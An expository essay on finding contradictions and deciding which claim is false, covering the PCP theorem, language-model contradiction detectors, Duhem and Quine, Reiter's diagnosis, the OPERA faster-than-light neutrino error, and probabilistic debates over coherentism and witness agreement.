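The author of a text can write it so that its errors take much less work to find. The PCP theorem, which computer scientists proved in 1992, shows how far this can go for formal proofs (PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof"). Anyone who has a formal proof can rewrite it so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The new version is longer, but its length is at most a fixed power of the original's. A correct proof always passes the check. If the statement is false, any supposed proof of it fails at least half the time, so its chance of passing ten independent checks is less than one in a thousand.

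Random checks on an ordinary proof would achieve very little. If one step in a million is wrong, reading 100 random steps finds it once in 10,000 attempts. The remedy is to rewrite the proof in a code with a large distance, so that any error breaks many constraints, and then to sample those. A simplified version works like this:

1. The author writes the proof as a string of binary digits and each of its steps as a parity constraint, which fixes whether the number of 1s in some group of digits is even or odd. A bad proof breaks at least one constraint, but perhaps only one.
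2. The author replaces the string with a table that gives the parity of every possible group of digits. For 101, the entry for the first two digits is "odd" and the entry for all three is "even". Any two different strings produce tables that differ in exactly half their entries.
3. The checker tests whether the table is genuine by picking two groups at random, then reading their entries and the entry for the digits that belong to exactly one of the two groups. In a genuine table the first two parities always add up to the third. If at least a tenth of the entries would have to change to make the table genuine, this test fails at least a tenth of the time.
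4. The checker tosses a coin for each of the proof's constraints and adds together those that come up heads. If only one constraint is broken, the total is wrong whenever it includes that one, which is half the time. The chance is also a half if several are broken.
5. The total is itself a constraint on the parity of one group of digits, so the checker can look it up in the table. To guard against a forger who altered just that entry, the checker works it out from two other entries, each chosen at random.

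Each round requires reading five bits, whether the proof has a hundred steps or a billion. Real proofs also need constraints in which digits are multiplied together, so the table must include the parities of products. Such a table has more than 2^1000 entries for a string of 1,000 digits, so the full theorem needs shorter codes. A later proof by Irit Dinur repeatedly transforms the network of constraints. Each transformation roughly doubles the share of constraints that a bad proof breaks, until that share is large enough for a few samples to find a broken one.

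Ordinary bodies of knowledge lack this property because nobody has encoded them. A false claim in a biography may conflict with three other claims, or with none. If it breaks three constraints out of a million, someone who checks 1,000 at random has about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding one. The Donation of Constantine came a little closer to having this property, by accident, because its false date conflicted with the facts in many passages.

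To encode a body of knowledge, someone would have to write out all its claims and constraints in a formal language. Even then, the code could only spread existing contradictions. A liar whose story conflicts with nothing could encode it correctly and pass every check.

### Searches of real text

Random sampling finds few contradictions in ordinary text, so researchers have built programs that look for the passages most likely to conflict with a given claim. In 2024 Skarlinski and colleagues described one called ContraCrow, which uses language models to extract the claims from a scientific paper, search the literature for relevant passages, and rate how strongly those passages contradict each claim. On a test in which half the statements were false, it flagged 7 per cent of the true ones, and its other published scores imply that it found only about half of the false ones.

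The researchers then ran ContraCrow on 93 randomly chosen biology papers. It flagged 6.85 per cent of the papers' 3,180 claims, or 2.34 per paper. A false-alarm rate of 7 per cent would be enough to explain every flag, so the experts' judgements matter a great deal. Experts who read ContraCrow's evidence and reasoning for 100 flagged claims agreed with it on 70 per cent of them. Skarlinski and colleagues worried that the reasoning might have swayed these experts, so they also gave five experts the same passages without the reasoning. These five agreed with one another on 75.5 per cent of claims but with ContraCrow on only 60.4 per cent. They were judging a mixture of flagged and unflagged claims, so the 70 and 60.4 per cent figures aren't directly comparable, but the estimate of at least 1.64 real contradictions per paper relies on the higher one.

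Semnani and colleagues used a similar program to check 700 facts drawn at random from the English Wikipedia of November 2024. The program flagged 44 as inconsistent with something elsewhere in the encyclopedia, and people who examined every flag confirmed 23. That is 3.3 per cent of the sample (with a 99 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 5.0 per cent), and the true share may be higher because the program can miss contradictions. The other 21 flags were false alarms, which made up nearly half of all the flags even though they affected only about 3 per cent of the remaining 677 facts.

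False alarms can outnumber real contradictions when contradictions are rare. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports tests on documents with either one planted self-contradiction or none. The better of two language models detected 77 to 79 per cent of the contradictions but also flagged 28 to 30 per cent of the sound documents. If one document in 20 contained a contradiction, that model would raise about seven false alarms for each contradiction it found.

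People and programs are both much better at recognising a contradiction than at finding it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested language models on 13 contradictions that a human reader had found in cancer research papers. When the models had the full papers, only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found any of them, and they found just one. Given only the relevant passages, GPT-5 recognised 12 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11. The two models also found contradictions in the full papers that the human reader had missed. In a small study by Semnani and colleagues, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7 per cent more inconsistencies per hour when a browser extension pointed them to likely ones.

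Contradictions are harder to find in longer texts, which contain more pairs of claims to compare. Singhal and colleagues trained a small language model separately on 22 tasks and tested it on texts of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Its average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 on tasks where the work grows in proportion to the text's length. It fell from 0.85 to 0.51 on tasks where the work grows with the square of the length or faster, which include finding all the contradictory claims in a set. Larger models' scores may fall less, but the number of possible comparisons grows just as fast for them.

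Searching for contradictions in stages can help. He and colleagues gave language models sets of about 30 claims into which they had inserted two to six contradictory pairs, and told them to keep as many consistent claims as possible. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the whole set at once, it kept only 62 per cent of the claims it should have kept. It kept 96 per cent with a procedure that repeatedly splits the set to isolate each conflict, and also checks claims from both halves together, since contradictory claims may end up in different halves. If every judgement were correct, the number needed to isolate one conflict would grow only with the logarithm of the number of claims. But judging whether a large set is consistent is the hard part. On a second collection of claims the gains were smaller, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better without the procedure.

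### Contradictions that are only apparent

Many flags turn out to be false because the two claims are not about quite the same thing. These are some of the cases that Semnani and colleagues had to sort out:

| Claim | Apparently conflicting claim | Why both may be true |
|---|---|---|
| The five-cent New York subway fare of 1904 equals $2 in 2023 money. | It equals $1.70. | One article may have rounded the figure. |
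| Chrysoberyl has the formula Al₂BeO₄. | Its formula is BeAl₂O₄. | Chemists use both ways of writing it. |
| Jonathan Browning was born in 1859. | Jonathan Browning was born in 1805. | They were son and father. |

Other false alarms came from claims about different periods, or from treating one person's belief as a denial of another's. Even trained people need rules for such cases. A population of "4.8 million" contradicts one of "5 million" only if the second figure isn't rounded.

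Some conflicts over definitions are hard to dismiss. Semnani and colleagues' annotators classified 331 facts as inconsistent, and about 11 per cent of these involved different definitions or interpretations of a term. More than half involved different numbers, and in 23 per cent of all 331 the numbers differed by a single unit, often in a date.

The problem is worse in scientific papers, because results depend on how the researchers obtained them. Suppose one paper reports that a drug raises the level of a protein and another reports that it lowers it. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that both can be right if the dose, tissue, time of measurement or method differed. *BioDivergence* (2026), a collection of conflicting biomedical claims for testing such searches, therefore counts a contradiction as direct only if the two claims are incompatible under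 matched conditions. It has a separate class for conflicts that a difference in conditions can explain, such as one between results in children and in adults.

Later evidence can also contradict a claim that was reasonable at the time. ContraCrow flagged a 1985 paper's claim that a certain protein occurs only in the fluid inside human connective-tissue cells, because later studies had found it in other parts of the cell. Skarlinski and colleagues caution that a contradicted claim is not necessarily wrong.

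A contradiction that seems to involve two claims therefore often involves many, because the claims that their conditions match must also be true. In the drug example, a searcher needs eight more facts: the dose, tissue, time and method from each paper. If papers report each fact 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all eight will be available for only about 17 per cent of such conflicts.

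## From a contradiction to the claim that is false

If two studies of a drug contradict each other even when their doses and methods match, at least one of them is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in the early twentieth century. He argued that physicists can't derive a prediction from a hypothesis alone, because they also need many other claims, including claims about how their instruments work. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of those other claims could be false.

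The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives one of Duhem's examples. Some physicists thought that light was a stream of particles, which implied that it would travel faster in water than in air. Others thought it was a wave, which implied the reverse. Foucault's experiment favoured the wave theory, and the physicist Arago apparently thought it had refuted the particle theory for good. Duhem replied that the failed prediction also relied on assumptions about how water acts on the particles. Physicists could have changed those assumptions and kept the particle theory.

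Quine extended the problem from physics to all knowledge. Suppose a woman believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, goes there and sees none. She could give up her belief about the houses, or she could conclude that she is on the wrong street, mistaken about what brick looks like, or hallucinating. Quine thought some of these responses were more reasonable than others. He thought people usually change as few beliefs as they can and choose the ones least central to the rest, a habit he called *conservatism*.

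Conservatism helped astronomers find the false claim in one case and misled them in another. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and questioned the assumption that the Sun had only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also found that Mercury's closest point to the Sun was shifting faster than the theory predicted. They again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. But there was no such planet. Newton's theory was wrong, and nobody explained the discrepancy satisfactorily until Einstein published his general theory of relativity.

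Duhem trusted scientists' "good sense" to decide when to give up a hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this probably doesn't help much, since the same sensible guess, that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit, was right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury. Astronomers could tell the two cases apart only by testing each guess separately. They could do this because each planet, if it existed, would have a location where they could look for it.

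### What verification adds

People can do better than guess if they have already tested some of the claims. Suppose a new claim has a 20 per cent chance of being false and a verified claim has a 1 per cent chance, independently of each other. Someone then notices that they contradict each other, so they can't both be true. Three possibilities remain:

| | Probability beforehand | Probability given the contradiction |
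|---|---|---|
| Only the new claim is false | 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198 | 95.2% |
| Only the verified claim is false | 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 | 3.8% |
| Both are false | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 | 1.0% |

Before the contradiction, the probability that at least one of the two claims was false was 0.208, so the probability that the new claim is false is now 0.2 / 0.208, or about 96 per cent. If each claim had started with a 20 per cent probability of being false, that probability would now be 0.2 / 0.36, or about 56 per cent, for both, and the contradiction would give no reason to doubt one more than the other.

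The new claim is less likely to be false if the contradiction involves many verified claims, because any of them could be false instead. With ten verified claims, the probability that the new claim is false drops from 96 to 72 per cent. With 29, it is just under half. Each verified claim is still very probably true, but at least one of the 29 is probably false. Duhem's physicists are often in this position, since a prediction may depend on dozens of assumptions that they have tested well but not perfectly.

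### Several contradictions at once

Further contradictions can narrow down which claim is false if they have a claim in common. Surveyors similarly use the pattern of residuals to find a faulty measurement. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gives a general method for claims that are simply true or false.

Reiter studied faulty devices. An engineer starts by assuming that each component works. A *conflict set* is a set of components that can't all be working, given what the engineer has observed. A *diagnosis* is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the observations. "Minimal" means that removing any component from the set would leave something unexplained, though another diagnosis may have fewer components.

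Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one member of every conflict set. Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams also based their method of diagnosis on conflict sets. (Reiter's theorem was sound, but Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that his procedure for listing the diagnoses could miss some, and published a corrected one.)

The same method works for claims. Suppose there are five claims and three contradictions among them: {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4} and {1, 5}. Rejecting claim 1 resolves all three contradictions. Anyone who keeps claim 1 must reject claims 4 and 5, as well as either 2 or 3. The diagnoses are therefore {1}, {2, 4, 5} and {3, 4, 5}.

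Reiter's example is a circuit that adds three binary digits using five gates, each performing one logical operation. The inputs are 1, 0 and 1, which add to 2, or 10 in binary, so the circuit should give 0 as the last digit and 1 as the carry. Instead it gives 1 and 0. The wrong last digit means that gates X1 and X2 can't both be working. The wrong carry means that X1, A2 and O1 can't all be working. Neither conflict involves the fifth gate.

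X1 alone could explain both errors, because its output feeds both calculations. If X1 is working, X2 must be faulty, and so must either A2 or O1. An engineer can decide between these explanations by measuring X1's output and checking whether it is correct.

The diagnosis with the fewest false claims is usually the most probable, because independent errors seldom occur together. If each of the five claims has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the probability that only claim 1 is false is 9,801 times the probability that only claims 2, 4 and 5 are false. Even if each has a 20 per cent chance, the probability that claim 1 is false, given the three contradictions, is about 95 per cent.

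That changes if people have tested claim 1 much more thoroughly than the others. Suppose its initial chance of being false is only 1 in 1,000, while the others still have a 20 per cent chance each. The three contradictions then raise claim 1's chance of being false to only 6.5 per cent, even though it appears in all of them. Diagnoses with more false claims also become more probable if the errors have a common cause. For example, if claims 2, 4 and 5 all come from one careless clerk, a single mistake may have made all three false.

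### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011, physicists announced a result that contradicted some of the best-tested claims in science. Neutrinos are particles that rarely interact with matter. The OPERA experiment, under the Gran Sasso massif in Italy, detected neutrinos sent through 730 kilometres of rock from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to relativity, neutrinos can't travel faster than light in a vacuum, but these seemed to arrive 57.8 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. The difference was about five times the stated uncertainty, so random error was unlikely to explain it.

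The result also clashed with earlier observations of neutrinos. The arrival times of neutrinos from a supernova in 1987 showed that their speed differed from that of light by less than 2 parts in a billion. The excess over the speed of light in OPERA's data was about 12,000 times larger. This was not a strict contradiction, because the supernova neutrinos had over a thousand times less energy, and perhaps only energetic neutrinos go faster than light. Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, pointed out that the effect would then have to shrink very rapidly at lower energies. It would also have to apply to all three types of neutrino, because other experiments would already have noticed even tiny differences in speed between them.

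Cohen and Glashow found another conflict, this time with OPERA's own data. They calculated that neutrinos moving that fast would repeatedly emit pairs of electrons and positrons (the electron's antiparticle), losing about three quarters of their energy each time. Few if any would reach Italy with more than 12.5 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of particle energy). But the beam's average energy was about 17 GeV, and OPERA had detected neutrinos above 12.5 GeV. ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, looked for the electron–positron pairs and found none.

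Someone determined to keep the result could still do so, as Duhem would have expected. *Pair Production Constraints on Superluminal Neutrinos Revisited* (2011) describes a model in which the neutrinos would escape Cohen and Glashow's limit. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (Evslin, 2011) discusses models in which neutrinos exceed the speed of light only inside dense matter. The supernova neutrinos had crossed mostly empty space, so they would not be evidence against these models.

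A timing error was a much simpler explanation, since it would remove all these conflicts at once. It was also easy to imagine, because timing the neutrinos required the OPERA team to measure the distance to CERN, synchronise clocks in two countries and correct for the delay in every cable. One signal took about 41,000 nanoseconds to travel underground along 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre. An unnoticed change of 0.15 per cent in that delay would be enough to explain the result.

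CERN explained in its announcement, *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, that many earlier searches for departures from relativity had found none. This made a change to Einstein's theory an unlikely explanation of the anomaly and gave physicists more reason to repeat the measurement.

The team's first repeat didn't find the fault. They had been timing neutrinos from pulses that lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, so they couldn't know exactly when each neutrino had set out. In autumn 2011 CERN sent pulses of only 3 nanoseconds, and about 20 neutrinos again seemed to arrive early. This ruled out the long pulses as the cause, but the new measurement still used the same fibre.

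The revised version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes what the team found that winter. A badly connected optical cable was letting too little light through to the underground clock, so the clock received its time signal 73 nanoseconds later than the team had assumed. The clock ran behind, which made the recorded arrival times too early. The team had measured the signal's delay in 2006 and confirmed it by a different method in 2007. Their claim about the delay was true then, but it became false when the cable problem began in about August 2008.

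They could date the problem using muons, particles that cosmic rays create. Over nearly five years, 306 muons had crossed both OPERA and LVD, a detector about 160 metres away. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, compared the times the two detectors recorded. Between August 2008 and December 2011, the difference between those times was shifted by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds from its value before and after. All the neutrino data in OPERA's analysis came from that period. The comparison required neither neutrinos nor the distance to CERN.

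*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) also helped to narrow down the cause. ICARUS had timed seven neutrinos from the short pulses, and on average they arrived within 0.3 nanoseconds of the time expected for light, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. ICARUS used the same beam and satellite link between the two laboratories, so a fault in either should have affected its result too, but the ICARUS team had measured the delay in their own fibre.

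Besides the loose cable, OPERA had a clock that ran slightly fast. This made some recorded times up to 74 nanoseconds too late, which hid part of the cable's error. Correcting only for the cable would have made the neutrinos appear about 15 nanoseconds late, roughly one and a half times the uncertainty. Someone who wanted the smallest sufficient explanation could have stopped there and missed the clock fault. With both corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, which is within the uncertainty. In June 2012 CERN announced that OPERA, ICARUS, LVD and a fourth experiment, Borexino, had all measured speeds consistent with that of light.

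### When the new claim is true

Physicists would have had the same reasons to doubt OPERA's result if it had been correct. A dense network of accepted claims can therefore lead people to reject true discoveries along with errors. A discovery will seem less believable the more accepted claims it contradicts.

The earlier calculation shows that if a new claim has a 20 per cent chance of being false and the verified claim it contradicts has a 1 per cent chance, someone who always rejects the new claim will be wrong about 4 times in 100. In each of those cases the verified claim is false, and people who followed this rule would never use a new claim to correct an old mistake.

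They can avoid this by treating a contradiction as a reason to test the claims again. Suppose several independent results contradict the same verified claim, and each result has a 20 per cent chance of being false. If the verified claim is true, all of those results must be false, and each additional result makes this five times less likely. The table shows the probability that the verified claim is false, for two levels of initial doubt.

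| Independent results against the verified claim | Initial doubt of 1% | Initial doubt of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 56% | 1% |
| 5 | 97% | 24% |
| 7 | over 99% | 89% |

Even a very well-tested claim should therefore be rejected eventually if enough independent results contradict it. Repeating OPERA's measurement with the same loose cable would not have produced an independent result.

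A dense network can also help a true discovery once people take it seriously. True claims can't contradict one another, so every contradiction that involves the discovery must also involve a false claim that people have accepted. As people compare the discovery with more facts, the same accepted claim may keep appearing in the contradictions, as claim 1 did among the five. But someone has to do the comparing. OPERA's result was famous, and several experiments tested it within months. Someone with a less famous result may not find anyone willing to repeat the work.

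Some sociologists of science draw a more radical conclusion from Duhem and Quine. They argue that career interests and politics often decide which claim scientists reject, because the evidence doesn't determine the choice. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that such arguments confuse weak forms of the problem with much stronger ones. Logic always allows more than one way to remove a contradiction, but that doesn't mean the evidence supports them all equally. The neutrino case favours Laudan, because physicists could measure the cable's delay whatever they hoped to find. Interests may still influence which claims people test.

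### Proof of a contradiction and proof of blame

Rejecting the wrong claim is especially harmful if someone will be punished for making it. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes a supply-chain system in which firms publish digitally signed records about goods and can lose a deposit for contradicting themselves. If two records break a rule, for example by placing the same goods in two places at once, anyone can prove it from the records and the rule, without inspecting the goods.

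Proving who is at fault is harder. The system assigns blame automatically in only two cases:

- One firm signed two records that can't both be true.
- One firm's own records show more of a product coming out of a process than went in.

If the conflicting records come from different firms, the system doesn't assign blame, and the proof becomes evidence for a human investigation. Suppose a sender understates the quantity in a shipment and the receiver truthfully records a larger one. The contradiction is certain, but the records don't show which firm lied. Cochinescu considered blaming whichever firm wrote its record later, but rejected the idea because it would punish the honest receiver in this case.

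A firm's own records can also conflict without any wrongdoing. A batch of goods may appear to improve in quality because it had an authorised treatment that the observer hasn't seen, so the system doesn't assign blame for that either.

Cochinescu tested the system on simulated records. Of 70 decisions about blame, 52 were against firms that had contradicted themselves and 7 against firms whose quantities didn't add up. The other 11 remained undecided. No honest firm lost its deposit, though that is mainly because the rules are so cautious.

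A justified penalty may still leave the facts unsettled. If a firm signs one record listing a batch's origin as Europe and another listing it as North America, the firm is at fault whichever is false. A buyer still needs other evidence to find out where the batch came from, because either record, or both, may be false.

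## What agreement and disagreement show about truth

If two records contradict each other, at least one is false. Agreement is less conclusive, because both records may contain the same mistake. C. I. Lewis explained in 1946 why agreement can still be strong evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may do little to confirm the story, but false witnesses could have told any of a huge number of stories, so they would be very unlikely to agree by chance. Lewis compared such a coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a very large collection several times in a row.

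A hypothetical example shows how much agreement among witnesses can strengthen a claim. Suppose exactly one of ten equally likely suspects is guilty, and Smith is one of the ten. Each witness has a 20 per cent chance of knowing who did it and naming him, and otherwise names one of the ten at random. If Smith is guilty, a witness names him with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If he is innocent, the probability is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. A report against Smith is therefore 3.5 times as likely if he is guilty. The odds of his guilt start at 1 to 9, and each independent report against him multiplies them by 3.5.

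| Testimony | Probability that Smith is guilty |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One witness names him | 28% |
| Two independent witnesses name him | 58% |
| Three do | 83% |
| Four do | 94% |
| Two name him, but the second merely copies the first | 28% |
| Two name him, but neither ever knows the culprit | 10% |

Agreement also makes the witnesses more credible. After a single report, the chance that the witness knew the culprit is still 20 per cent. It rises to 41 per cent when a second, independent witness names the same man.

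Lewis applied the same reasoning to memory, treating each recollection like a witness's report. He thought a recollection must have some credibility of its own before its agreement with others can support it, but that nobody needs to know how much. That is true if there are enough reports. If each witness had only a 1 per cent chance of knowing the culprit, 23 who all named Smith would still make his guilt slightly more likely than not. But for a given number of reports, how much credibility each one has matters a great deal. Two such witnesses would raise the probability only from 10 to 12 per cent, although they agree just as completely as the two who raise it to 58.

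### Can worthless witnesses support one another?

Defending coherentism in 1985, the philosopher Laurence BonJour made the stronger claim that witnesses need no initial credibility, and he argued that Lewis's own example shows this. If the witnesses are independent and agree closely enough, he thought, the only available explanation will eventually be that they are telling the truth, even if they are known to be habitual liars.

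Michael Huemer tested this claim with a proof in 1997, and Erik Olsson later generalised it. Let A be the claim that Smith is guilty, and let E₁ and E₂ be the reports of two witnesses who name him. The proof assumes that each report is worthless taken alone, so P(A | E₁) = P(A | E₂) = P(A). It also assumes *conditional independence*:

- P(E₂ | E₁ and A) = P(E₂ | A)
- P(E₂ | E₁ and not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A)

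In other words, anyone who already knows whether Smith is guilty learns nothing from one witness about what the other will say. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, distinguishes this condition from the simpler one that one report never makes the other more likely. Honest witnesses usually fail the simpler condition because they respond to the same facts. In the example, the chance that the second witness names Smith rises from 10 to 13.6 per cent once the first has done so, even though the two have never spoken.

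The proof has three steps:

1. If E₁ doesn't change the probability of A, then by Bayes' theorem the first witness is equally likely to name Smith whether he is guilty or not. Call this probability *a*. The second witness likewise names him with the same probability, *b*, in either case.
2. By conditional independence, both witnesses name him with probability *ab* if he is guilty, and also with probability *ab* if he is innocent.
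3. Their agreement is therefore equally likely either way, so P(A | E₁ and E₂) = P(A).

The same steps work for any number of witnesses. Olsson's version also covers witnesses who report different things that fit together, such as when one says that Robert has a gun and another says that he is a professional criminal.

Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* explains why BonJour's claim still seems plausible. Suppose each witness either always tells the truth or always lies, and we have no more reason to expect one than the other. Each report is still evidence, even though such witnesses seem to have no credibility, because a liar has nine innocent people to choose from and names any particular one of them only one time in nine. A single report therefore raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10 to 50 per cent, and a second raises it to 90. A report is worthless in the sense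 of the proof only if the witness is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

So BonJour was partly right about liars. When witnesses lie 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, their reports still make Smith's guilt more likely, and three that agree raise its probability to 56 per cent. If the witnesses lie 90 per cent of the time, their agreement has no effect, and if they lie more often than that, it makes his guilt less likely. Roche argues that coherentists need coherence to support truth only when we don't know how reliable the sources are, and the proof does not rule that out. On Lewis's terms, though, a report that raises a probability from 10 to 50 per cent already has plenty of credibility of its own.

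### Objections to the proof

Huemer originally took the proof to refute coherentism but later changed his mind. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, an essay based on his 2011 article of the same name, he argues that conditional independence is too strong a condition. An independence condition is meant to exclude cases such as copying. Agreement between two reports can support a claim as long as the second report, given the first, is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

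Suppose, for example, that a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, two witnesses always give the same answer, which is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". If it is false, each witness independently picks "yes" or "no" at random, with equal probability. A "yes" from one witness is no evidence either way, because its probability is one half whether the claim is true or false. But both witnesses say "yes" half the time if the claim is true and only a quarter of the time if it is false, so two "yes" answers raise the claim's probability to two thirds.

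Two "no" answers also raise it to two thirds, which is absurd if the answers are meant as testimony. Huemer shows that this always happens when individually worthless reports become evidence by agreeing. His solution is to redefine a worthless report as one that has no effect when the other witness does *not* make the same claim. That avoids the absurd result, but it also lets in ordinary witnesses. Two independent people who each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time meet his new conditions, since a "yes" and a "no" cancel out. Yet if only one of them has spoken, that answer is already evidence. Huemer's conditions are therefore compatible with Lewis's view that agreement strengthens credibility which is already there. (Huemer still finds coherentism implausible, for other reasons.)

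Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, accepts the proof but denies that each report must change someone's opinion on its own before the reports' agreement can. He recalls noticing a curious shadow in his young son's room one night and dismissing it. A day later his son said something like "snake", and a few days after that his daughter said "Oh, it's a snake". The children often pretended to see animals, so neither remark would normally have meant much. But the three events together made him search the room, and he found a snake.

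Poston argues that the agreement showed him that each event had been evidence all along. He compares this to assuming that an ordinary coin is fair. Someone completely certain of that could not change their mind after seeing 723 heads in 1,000 tosses, because the rule for updating probabilities can never lower a certainty. A sensible person would drop the assumption instead. Critics reply that the toddler's playful remark alone might have made an ideal reasoner slightly more confident that there was a snake. The story also fits that reading. If a snake in the room made a toddler even slightly more likely to say "snake", the remark was weak evidence that his father was reasonably ignoring. Poston's examples show how people can fail to notice such weak evidence until it accumulates, but they don't show that evidence can arise where there was none.

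Two other replies question whether the proof describes real cases. Duddy (2014), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the proof does not apply when witnesses also agree on incidental details. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, uses ECHO, a model by the philosopher Paul Thagard, to examine the problem. Thagard's approach is to find the division of claims into accepted and rejected that satisfies the most constraints, rather than to calculate probabilities. But it gives reports of observations some acceptability of their own, so it doesn't rely on coherence alone either.

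### Does more coherence make truth more likely?

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that a more coherent set of claims can be less likely to be true than a less coherent one, even if each claim has some credibility. In their example, a detective has good evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him 200 miles away at the time. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness must have seen. The detective's beliefs now fit together better, but there are more of them, and a longer list of claims can't be more likely to be entirely true than a shorter list it contains.

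Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that this comparison ignores the evidence for the added claim. Suppose one person says Tweety is a bird and another says Tweety can't fly. A third then says Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both could be true. Before anyone speaks, there is a 1 per cent chance that Tweety is a penguin, a 1 per cent chance that it is another flightless bird, a 49 per cent chance that it is a bird that flies, and a 49 per cent chance that it is neither a bird nor able to fly. Each person is right 80 per cent of the time.

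Before anyone speaks, the first two claims have a 2 per cent chance of both being true, and all three have a 1 per cent chance. After the first two people speak, the chance that both are right is about 8 per cent. After the third speaks, the chance that all three are right is about 14 per cent. The longer list is now more probable than the shorter one was after two reports, because a third report supports it.

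Philosophers needed a way to measure coherence to find out whether it generally has this effect. Lewis's definition doesn't allow for degrees of coherence, and it can also give odd results. Olsson imagines a town where only students like parties, only people in their eighties watch birds, and hardly anyone is both a student and in their eighties. Four claims describe a murder suspect there: he is a student, he likes parties, he is in his eighties, and he watches birds. Each claim is more likely given the other three, so the set is coherent by Lewis's definition, even though almost no one fits all four.

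Two simple measures for a pair of claims are:

- *overlap*, P(A and B) / P(A or B), which is 1 whenever the claims are equivalent
- Tomoji Shogenji's measure, P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)], which is higher when the claims agree on something more specific

If two witnesses both name Smith as the sole culprit out of ten suspects, the overlap is 1 and Shogenji's measure is 10. If both say only that the culprit is one of the same three suspects, the overlap is still 1 but Shogenji's measure falls to 3.3.

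### The impossibility theorems

A coherent story from unreliable witnesses can be less credible than a less coherent one from excellent witnesses, so a fair comparison has to hold other things equal. Philosophers disagree about which things. Two theorems show that under certain conditions no measure of coherence can always give the more probable set of claims the higher score. Both assume conditional independence and witnesses with some individual credibility, as in the situation Lewis described.

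Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the first theorem in 2003. They compare two sets of three claims that have the same prior probability of being entirely true and are reported by equally reliable witnesses. After the reports, one set is more likely to be true if the witnesses are less reliable, and the other if they are more reliable. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability.

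Olsson's 2005 theorem holds the initial probability that the witnesses are reliable fixed but lets the prior probability of what they say vary. We can do the same in the example of the suspects by comparing a case with two suspects and a case with ten. The table gives the probability that two agreeing witnesses have named the culprit.

| Chance that each witness knows | Two suspects | Ten suspects |
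|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 58% |
| 50% | 90% | 93% |

Agreement on one of ten suspects is more striking, but his guilt was less likely to begin with, and agreement between poor witnesses doesn't raise its probability enough to compensate. Shogenji's measure scores the agreement on one of ten higher (10 against 2), so the first row is a counterexample to it. A measure that ranked them the other way would fail in the second row. The theorem does not apply to overlap, which gives both a score of 1. But Olsson uses another example to show that more overlap doesn't always make truth more likely. Suppose two people report that a die landed on one, while in another case 99 people report a one and a hundredth reports "one or two". The overlap is 1 in the first case and only a half in the second, though the second provides much stronger evidence for a one.

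Huemer objects that both theorems hold too little fixed. He argues that the prior probability of each individual claim should be equal too, and that the proofs no longer work with this extra condition. Schupbach (2015), in *The Possibility of Coherentism and the Stringency of Ceteris Paribus Conditions*, discusses his own "possibility result", which also uses stricter conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that under such conditions coherence may come to imply truth by definition. If two pairs of claims must match in the probability of each claim and in the probability that both are true, neither pair can be more coherent than the other.

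Huemer also rejects the assumption that coherence depends only on the content of the claims. If one witness says the same thing twice, the content is the same as when two witnesses each say it once, but only the second case is agreement. Olsson's side replies that without this assumption coherentism would keep little of its original appeal, since people ordinarily think of coherence as a relation among the contents of claims.

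Other philosophers accept the theorems but argue that coherence is still useful. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set is usually also the more probable one. Coherence could then be a rule of thumb that sometimes fails. Hartmann and Borut Trpin, among others, have recently proposed further measures in the article *Why Coherence Matters*.

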